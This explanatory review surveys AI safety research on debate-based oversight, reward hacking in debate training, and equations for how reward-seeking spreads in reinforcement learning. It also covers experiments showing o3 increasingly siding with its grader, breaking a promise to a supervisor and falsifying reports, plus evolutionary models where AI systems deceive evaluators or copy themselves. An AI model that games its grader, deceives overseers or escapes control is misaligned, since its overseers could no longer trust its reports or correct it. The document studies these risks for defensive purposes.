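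The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets, with three rounds per debate. On three datasets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. It is encouraging that stronger debaters weren't harder to judge, but this is partly because the debaters always took opposite sides, so extra skill could help the honest side as much as the dishonest one.

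Engels and colleagues also consider a chain in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to work, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, they estimate a 51.7% chance that debate succeeds. Their estimates for three other contests between a monitor and a system trying to evade it range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

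Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for a 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability.

### From equilibrium to training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat their protocol as a leader–follower game with Alice as the leader. They show that if Alice almost always knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable argument, she answers nearly every question correctly at every approximate equilibrium. But developers have to use the systems that training produces, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

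In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Under replicator dynamics, the shares of the population playing each move circle around this point without getting closer, so it is a fixed point but not an attractor. Irving and colleagues describe a similar risk for debate. Systems might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a dishonest strategy that appears by chance.

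The proof doesn't show how to train Bob either. It constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, but debate is meant for cases where nobody has those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob has learned to respond well, because a dishonest Alice can also score highly against a weak Bob.

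In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

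This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. That preference is a systematic error, so the theorems about random errors don't cover it. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but left critics less room to explain complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

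## Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward? Equations for how traits spread in training

The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit its judge because doing so earned reward. It may only have picked up habits that happened to earn reward, or it may have worked out what the judge would accept and written that. Researchers call the second behavior reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that instead of simply doing the task. The grader is whatever scores a model's attempts, such as a set of software tests or another model.

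Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The two may behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when nobody is grading. A safety test also has a grader, so a reward-seeking model may pass it and still behave badly elsewhere.

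### Starting odds and selection

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that scores well, but how common it becomes also depends on how likely it was at the start. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have scored well, simply because they never tried them.

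The starting odds matter because different motives can earn the highest reward. A reward-seeker pursues the reward itself. A schemer pursues a different long-term goal, such as power, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. A model can also have a set of narrow habits that together cover every training task. The motive developers intended is at a disadvantage wherever the grader makes mistakes, because a model that exploits the mistakes scores higher.

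When several motives score equally well in training, selection alone doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. Pressure towards simplicity may favour a single general motive over a collection of separate habits, while pressure towards speed may favour the habits, because they need less reasoning. Scheming may be more likely because many different goals can lead to it, since almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme. Nobody has measured the relative strength of these effects.

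The equations also leave out much of what companies do. Developers test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This adds a further round of selection, in which a reward-seeker may do badly. If a test openly offers reward for harmful behaviour, the reward-seeker takes the offer and the developers find out.

### A rare trait with a small advantage

*Physics of RL* turns this verbal account into a toy model. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts involve reward-seeking. These attempts earn an average reward of *s*, the reward-seeking skill. The others earn *l*, the local skill, which consists of habits that help in one environment (a type of task with its own grader) and may be useless in another. The average reward is

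*R* = *p* *s* + (1 − *p*) *l*

If *p* is 1%, *s* is 0.6 and *l* is 0.4, the average is 0.402. Reward-seeking becomes more common while *s* is larger than *l*. Both skills improve with practice, and each gets practice only from the attempts that use it. The simplest equations with these properties are

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)

d*s*/d*t* = *a* *p* *s*(1 − *s*)

d*l*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *p*) *l*(1 − *l*)

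The equation for *p* is the replicator equation. The constants *a* and *b*, called learnabilities, determine how fast each skill improves with practice. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *l*(1 − *l*) slow each skill's improvement as it approaches the maximum reward of 1.

The growth of *p* is easier to follow through its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds rise at a rate of exactly *s* − *l*. If *s* − *l* stays at 0.2, *p* takes 4.6 ÷ 0.2 = 23 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%.

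But the advantage may not last. At the start, the model practices ordinary attempts 99 times as much as reward-seeking ones, so its ordinary skill can catch up. If we assume for simplicity that the advantage decays at a rate of 0.1, it is 0.2 × e^(−0.1*t*) at time *t*.

| Time | Reward-seeking if the advantage lasts | Reward-seeking if the advantage decays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 3.5% |
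| 23 | 50% | 5.8% |
| 46 | 99% | 6.8% |

In the last column, the log-odds can rise by at most 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, however long training continues. The odds therefore grow by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, from 1 in 99 to 7.4 in 99, and reward-seeking levels off just below 7%. A model that started at 10% would end at 45% after the same training. This is a simple case of the behavioural selection model, since the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor for selection.

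Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if its learnability is high enough. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests this could happen because thinking explicitly about reward might lead a model to try more effective strategies, even if it is bad at them at first. The commenter also thinks it quite plausible that narrower drives make the best strategies easier to find, which would favour local skill instead.

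### Why more varied training favours strategies that transfer

Training in one environment can change behaviour in others. Suppose that training in each environment pushes the model towards reward-seeking in every other environment a tenth as strongly as in its own, while ordinary skill doesn't transfer. With *N* environments, the log-odds of reward-seeking then rise 1 + 0.1(*N* − 1) times as fast in each as they would without transfer, while the advantage still decays at a rate of 0.1.

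| Environments | Final share, with unlimited training | Final share, with 400 units of training divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 31% | 30% |
| 14 | 50% | 44% |
| 20 | 77% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 87% |

The middle column is a slightly unfair comparison, because 50 environments get 50 times as much training as one. The last column fixes the total at 400 units. With 50 environments, each gets only 8 units, so ordinary skill has little time to catch up in any of them, but training in each one still partly strengthens reward-seeking in the other 49. This only matters much when the total is large enough. With a total of 100 units, reward-seeking never gets much above 10%, whatever the number of environments.

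In the more detailed simulations in *Physics of RL*, environments differ in how easy they are to learn and how much reward-seeking helps, and similar environments affect one another more. Reward-seeking still increases as training becomes more varied, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill.

The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The author plotted it against the starting probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic axes, and the boundary was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor. In this model, making reward-seeking rare before training postpones the problem, but enough variety can overcome any starting probability above zero. The author rescaled some of the simulations to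 make them comparable, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the numbers of environments.

The simplified version above doesn't reproduce the straight line. Starting from 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, it needs 14, 26 and 38 environments, so each tenfold reduction adds about 12 environments instead of multiplying the number. This difference matters a lot to a company that wants to know how much safety it gains by making reward-seeking rarer. Which one happens depends on how quickly training reinforces rare behavior.

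### When two motives earn the same reward

The research group Geodesic examines this in a toy model in which an AI system chooses between three actions. Each action has a weight that determines its probability, and training changes the weight in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

Training can only reinforce actions that the system tries, so a rare action gains weight slowly even if it scores well. With two actions, the log-odds of the better one rise at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*) times its advantage, where *p* is its current probability. If reward-seeking starts at 1% and has an advantage of 0.2, its log-odds initially rise by 0.004 per unit of time instead of 0.2, and it takes 270 units to reach a probability of 50% instead of 23. If we use this rule in the example with several environments, the critical diversity is about 260 for a starting probability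 of 1%, and it grows about tenfold each time that probability falls tenfold, to 2,500 at 0.1% and 25,000 at 0.01%.

Geodesic's rule also amplifies differences in frequency between equally rewarded actions. Suppose that before training, a model succeeds in 6% of attempts because it wants to help and in 4% because it wants reward, and fails in the other 90%. The replicator equation keeps the ratio at 6 to 4, so when the success rate reaches 99%, the shares are 59% and 40%. Under Geodesic's rule, they are about 91.5% and 7.5%, because the model acts on the more common motive more often, which makes that motive even more common. If the wish for reward had started at 6% and the wish to help at 4%, the wish for reward would have ended at about 91.5%.

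In one of Geodesic's simulations, aligned and misaligned patterns of thought produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical success rates throughout training, so the grader's scores don't distinguish them. Only the runs that started with more of the aligned patterns behave well afterwards.

Favourable starting odds give less protection when the grader is flawed. In another simulation, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns to do the tasks honestly, but switches to cheating if training continues for long enough. Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited number of sampled attempts. Some simulated runs that should have stayed honest throughout happened to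 sample cheating early and learned it. Larger batches and smaller updates reduce this risk.

Geodesic stresses that the toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way. The results depend on giving each action a separate weight, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. Geodesic cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) built language models with mixtures of motives and observed similar learning, but these were artificial cases. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, concludes from such models that developers should ask whether a change in training targets a model's actions or its motives. Puria adds that nobody should be confident in predicting the effects of targeting motives.

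### Objections to the equations

A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that the model ignores the difficulty of learning a skill and the effort of using it. The author doesn't appear to have replied, but does note in a footnote that the argument ignores penalties for long reasoning. Such penalties could change the result. Suppose thinking about the grader lowers the score by 0.02 points per attempt in the single-environment example. Reward-seeking then peaks at 3.7% after 23 units of time, when its advantage has shrunk to 0.02. After that, the penalty exceeds the advantage, and by about 100 units reward-seeking is back at 1% and still falling. But the difficulty of learning could also help reward-seeking, as the commenter noted, because one general skill may be easier to learn than dozens of local ones.

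The model also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. The author calls this "probably pretty unrealistic", since an AI that has learned to program can use that ability whatever its motive. In a better model, ordinary skill would help reward-seekers, but reward-seeking skill wouldn't help non-reward-seekers. The author points out that reward-seeking would then win more easily than in the published model. In the single-environment example, sharing skills would make ordinary attempts catch up more slowly. If this halved the decay rate to 0.05, reward-seeking would end at 36% instead of 7%.

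The author also concedes that classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not is unrealistic. Replying to another commenter, the author explained that the intended contrast is between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. A reward-seeker in this sense need not behave badly, since it might work out what a good grader would want and do that. The commenter then objected that this contrast mixes the question of whether a model plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it could tamper with. This is a real problem because a model that aims to pass a test and one that aims to take control of its grader count as the same type, even though they carry very different risks.

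Traits other than reward-seeking also transfer between environments, which further weakens the argument from variety. One commenter gave the example of arithmetic, and the wish to follow instructions presumably transfers too. Varied training therefore favours whatever is generally useful, and the equations give no reason to expect reward-seeking unless it earns more reward than the alternatives. It would do so mainly where graders reward something other than what the instructions ask for, or where thinking about the grader helps a model work out what an unclear task requires. If that is right, better graders and clearer tasks would reduce the risk even when training is very varied.

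### Do real training runs follow such equations?

The general form has some support. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how a response's probability changes in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The probability grows in proportion to itself and to a measure of success, as in the replicator equation, with random terms added because training uses samples. The measure of success also covers other responses, weighted by how much training on each affects this one. Geodesic's rule is roughly the special case in which training on one response has no such effect on the others. How fast a rare motive spreads in a language model should therefore depend on how strongly training on one instance of it reinforces other instances, which someone would have to measure.

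The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical test. Before reinforcement learning, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses. Other companies had reported that most safety-relevant behaviour is already present after this stage. Beam's researchers found that behaviour at this stage was informative, but that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often it occurred. They made better predictions by combining how common a behaviour was after fine-tuning with how much the reward function favoured it.

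They also derived an equation for the reward itself:

d*R*/d*t* = *κησ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts at the same task, and *κη* is a constant that sets the speed. Reward rises only while some attempts do better than others, because otherwise there is nothing to select. For a task that a model either passes or fails, *σ* is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.3 when 90% do and 0.1 when 99% do, so progress slows as the success rate nears 100%. Progress stops if every attempt fails. The researchers fitted the constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

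They used such predictions to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting. This is good evidence that simple selection equations can be useful to developers. But *p* is much harder to measure for reward-seeking than for bullet points, which anyone can count, because a model may seek reward without any sign of it in the text.

The most ambitious attempt to measure such pressures is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for identifying and quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let developers address the cause of a misaligned trait, and to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with testable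 ones. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups.

In the earlier example with several environments, we can separate the pressures by hand. With 14 environments, the log-odds of reward-seeking in each one rise by 4.6, with 2.0 coming from training in that environment and 2.6 from training in the other 13. A developer who examined each environment separately would miss the second part, which is more than half of the increase. This calculation illustrates the general idea, not the framework's own terms.

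### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A direct way to look for reward-seeking is to read a model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late stage of training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't reliably measure reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%.

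The researchers therefore measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a computer program and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as

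grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

A single set of documents wouldn't be enough. A model that read only that the grader likes a certain style might use that style because the documents brought it to mind, or because the model assumed that users like it too. If the prompt states the preference instead, models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants to see.

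To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a weaker cheating model based on Kimi K2.5.

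They then applied the method to successive stages of o3's training, before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, developers and a fictional EU regulation, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's preference for one over the other stayed small and changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later versions just absorbed the documents better or became more obedient to everyone.

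In the tests of honesty, the model needed a tool to complete a task but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
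|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. This improvement is worrying because the honesty might disappear if the model came to believe that the grader rewarded something else. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

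These results are strong evidence that o3 became more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted, but weaker evidence for the equations. The grader gap measures how much behaviour depends on a belief, whereas *p* is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking. The researchers also followed only one training run and didn't vary the number of environments in it, so they couldn't test whether variety caused the change. They suggest that awareness of being trained or tested may also make reward-seeking easier to discover, and that this awareness is rising in newer models.

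### An open model without the effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried and failed to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Vigji did the work during a training course and released the code, documents and results.

Reinforcement learning seems to have had a related effect on this family of models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that during their initial training on text, the models almost never remarked that they might be being tested. Such remarks became common with supervised fine-tuning, largely disappeared when the models learned from pairs of better and worse responses, and increased again with reinforcement learning. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. This doesn't contradict vigji's result,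 because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader, but it suggests that remarks about tests are a poor substitute for measuring the grader gap.

The toy model allows several explanations for the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. Olmo 3's training may have been less varied, its starting probability of reward-seeking may have been lower, or thinking about the grader may have brought it little advantage. But the same equations could have fit the opposite result with different numbers. They can predict a model's behavior only if someone measures these quantities before training it.

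*Physics of RL* argues that trying to study how reward-seeking spreads by analysing existing large training runs is hopeless, because too many things change at once. It instead proposes experiments on small models. Researchers would first make reward-seeking common enough for training to find it, and measure how much it helps in each environment. They would then train copies on single environments and check whether larger advantages lead to faster growth. Finally, they would train other copies on groups of environments to see whether reward-seeking wins from a lower starting probability when training is more varied. To separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training, they would also have to keep total compute the same in every run.

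## What would evolution favour among AI systems that design their successors?

The equations for reward-seeking describe selection within one training run. Selection can also act among AI systems, because developers build on the ones that do well and abandon the rest. AI systems increasingly do part of the design work, so a system's traits may affect both how many successors it has and what they are like.

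*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a company has one AI system that is easy to switch off and another that its daily operations depend on. The company will probably keep the second for longer and base more of its later systems on it. Similarly, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so it will tend to get better results, and competitors will copy it.

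### Does AI development meet the conditions for natural selection?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must reproduce more than others.

AI systems vary, since companies train different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. They also inherit traits, because new models reuse the code, data and designs of old ones. But inheritance is less orderly in AI than in animals. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and that engineers can make large planned changes in one step. Both make natural selection a weaker explanation of the resulting systems.

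The third condition holds in that people copy some systems more than others, but it is unclear what counts as reproduction. A model with a billion users may influence later designs less than an obscure one whose outputs became training data. Hendrycks counts any spread of a system's information as fitness, which makes the condition easy to meet but fitness hard to measure.

Hendrycks also lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres as examples that meet all three conditions. Meeting them therefore implies that some traits will spread, but not that selfishness will be one of them.

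### Breeding as an alternative comparison

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is more like animal breeding than natural selection in the wild. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and such breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as evolution in the wild does. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection without a breeder. They don't claim that breeding makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

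Hendrycks anticipated the objection and replied that breeders who compete with one another can't choose freely, because they have to pick whatever keeps them in business. This is a good reply to anyone who expects developers' good intentions to decide the outcome, but it shows only that developers will select for competitiveness. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, customers and regulators all reward obedient, helpful systems.

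Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think even breeding is riskier with AI than with animals. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which didn't affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which might affect their control over AI. Boudry responds that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller and colleagues, adds that breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

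Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, partly because any imperfect attempt to remove them would favour the ones hardest to remove. They disagree about how soon this could happen. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry expects that defenders could contain escaped systems much as they contain computer viruses. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

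### A tree of designs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) assumes that people still control which systems reproduce, but that variation comes from AI systems designing their successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it.

Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree. Each program has branches to the successors it might design, with a probability for each, and no program ever appears twice. The state is the amount of each program that is running in the present generation. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. People control fitness, but they don't control what a program designs. The rule for the next generation is

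*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*ₘₙ *f*ₙ *y*ₙ(*t*)

Here *y*ₙ(*t*) is the present amount of program *n*, *f*ₙ is its fitness and *Q*ₘₙ is the probability that it designs program *m*. Dividing each program's amount by the total gives its share of the population.

In a population of organisms without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the average, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next average is 2.5. Average fitness can never fall, because variance is never negative. When offspring differ from their parents, the Price equation adds a second term, the average change in fitness from parent to offspring. In organisms this term is usually negative, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. When AI systems design their successors,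 it could be large and positive or large and negative, so average fitness need not rise.

In Harris's simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor. If every successor has half its parent's fitness, average fitness falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and is about 0.001 after ten generations. Selection can't prevent this decline because each generation contains only one program. Harris notes that a temporary drop in fitness may be a necessary step towards later success, which could explain why an AI system would design worse successors.

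In a second example, each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. Fitness changes by 0.5 in the first generation, and the size of the change halves in each generation after that.

| Generation | Fitness of the programs | Average fitness | Share descended from the better first successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
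| 3 | 0.125 to 1.875 | 1.45 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.0625 to 1.9375 | 1.55 | 96% |

Better and worse designs cancel out here, so the whole increase in average fitness comes from selection and matches Fisher's formula. The average approaches 2, a fitness that no program ever reaches.

A program's own fitness matters less in the long run than its descendants' fitness. Suppose equal amounts of two programs are running. Program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A's line makes up 67% of the population after one generation, then 57%, 47% and 37%, and eventually it dies out. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A's line and 1.5 for B's. This kind of evolution favours systems that are good at designing good designers, and these may not be the systems that perform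 best today.

### What it takes for fitness to reach its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies, so a run of bad designs can't erase the fitness that earlier programs reached. If programs instead have only a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as themselves, average fitness may fluctuate forever.

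The drawback of this guarantee is that locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population, as Harris also proves, so almost every running system will have stopped designing anything new.

The locking assumption also requires a locked copy to keep the same fitness forever, but people decide what counts as fitness and they change their minds. When developers replace a benchmark (a standard test of ability), a copy's fitness can change even though its code hasn't. A company could avoid this by always allocating computing power according to the same task, but it would then get systems that are very good at a task it may no longer care about. The tree also leaves out merged codebases, communication between AI systems and any response by AI systems to one another or to people, so it isn't an answer to Boudry and Friederich's point about tangled lines of descent.

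### When fitness and human benefit come apart

People want AI systems to be beneficial, but evolution in this model depends only on fitness. Harris treats a program's benefit as partly random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If this average varies smoothly with fitness and fitness converges to its maximum, the expected benefit converges to the average benefit at that maximum, which may not be the highest available. If systems become more useful up to a certain fitness, but beyond it gain resources mainly by pleasing the people who allocate those resources, evolution will go past the fitness at which systems are most useful. If one bad program can do unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when almost all programs have reached maximum fitness.

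Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. A program passes on each part independently of the other. Under the same assumptions as before, both parts converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 2, the highest total is 12, and a population can approach it only by becoming as deceptive as possible.

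The theorem gives no timescale for this. Suppose two kinds of system differ only in that one deceives its evaluators, and deceivers start as 1% of the population. If deception raises fitness by 20%, they reach half the population in about 25 generations. If it raises fitness by 2%, they need about 230. With a new generation every few months, 230 generations would take many decades, but AI systems that design their own successors might get through them much faster.

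This result makes the comparison with breeding less reassuring, because deception spreads in Harris's model even though people control reproduction throughout. Boudry and Friederich had argued that explaining selfishness by deception is circular, since a system that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish. Harris's argument is not circular, because it requires only that some designs mislead evaluators more than others and that their successors inherit this tendency.

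Boudry's stronger reply is that AI companies retrain models when they notice deception, so deception lowers fitness. Whether it does depends on how often they notice. Suppose successful deception gives a system 10% more computing power, and a system loses everything if evaluators catch it. Deception then increases a system's computing power on average only if evaluators catch it less than about 9% of the time. Nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, and the chance of detection may fall as systems become more capable.

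Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. This would remove selection for deceiving people, though systems could still evolve to exploit flaws in the task. It would also be hard to apply to tasks such as giving honest advice, which have no automatic test.

### A simulated population of deceptive beliefs

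*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when developers choose models by their scores on an alignment test. Each new model copies its parent's beliefs, with random replacements in some versions, so the simulation covers selection but not models designing their successors.

Every belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on the test score, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. The correlation between the two values, *ρ*, represents how well the test tracks true value. A second parameter, *β*, sets the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 more than another is 1.1 times as likely to become a parent when *β* is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

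In the first version, models copy their parents exactly. When the test gave no information about true value (*ρ* = 0), 35% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, compared with an expected 25% at the start. With a perfect test (*ρ* = 1), none were deceptive at the end. The final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so evaluators couldn't have used them to tell a harmful population from a good one. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

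Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these two figures overstates the effect of evolution, because some neutral-cluster beliefs also counted as deceptive from the start. Random replacements, which play the role of mutations, then gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, they raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with these mutations, stronger selection slightly lowered the models' true value, from −0.058 at *β* = 1 to −0.083 at *β* = 15.

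Eicher also compared several ways of reducing deception with an unchanged baseline. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help on its own, and it lowered true value by 0.060. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to detect true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores by 0.101, which a company might not accept. Combining both measures with mutation worked best. It cut the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.122, without significantly changing test scores.

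The main result largely follows from the selection rule that the simulation's author put in. When *ρ* is 0, selection favours beliefs with a positive signal, and half of those are harmful by construction, so deceptive beliefs have to increase. Improving the evaluators raises the correlation by assumption, so a drop in deception is unsurprising. The simulation is more informative where the rule doesn't make the answer obvious, as with the updated tests that made matters worse. That finding may still depend on the chosen settings, since Eicher didn't take any of them from real models.

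Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, but didn't test the measures in pairs, so two of them might work as well as all three. The simulation also doesn't directly penalise harmful beliefs. If developers withdraw models that do visible harm, as Boudry says they do, both true value and the test score would affect reproduction. Eicher proposes that future work add such a penalty for the most harmful beliefs.

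## Will oversight keep pace with AI that builds AI? A calibrated model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

Harris's and Eicher's models contain no measurements of real AI systems, and neither includes AI systems that help people with oversight, which means checking and correcting what AI systems do. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to monitor AI agents and assess newly trained models, as well as to generate training data and write research code for later ones. Cooperative systems in these jobs help people find and correct faults in the next generation, but uncooperative ones could let faults through, and the next generation might then do the checking even less well.

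In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published equations for this race and estimated their parameters from public data. David Johnston designed the model and directed the work, while AI systems did the derivations and programming. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system and doesn't claim its forecasts are reliable.

### Two pools of labour

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a mature audit of the same AI model in the same setting would later flag it, and if it also tends to produce successors that behave the same way. EleutherAI counts tasks instead of AI models, so an AI model that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks supplies 5% uncooperative and 95% cooperative labour.

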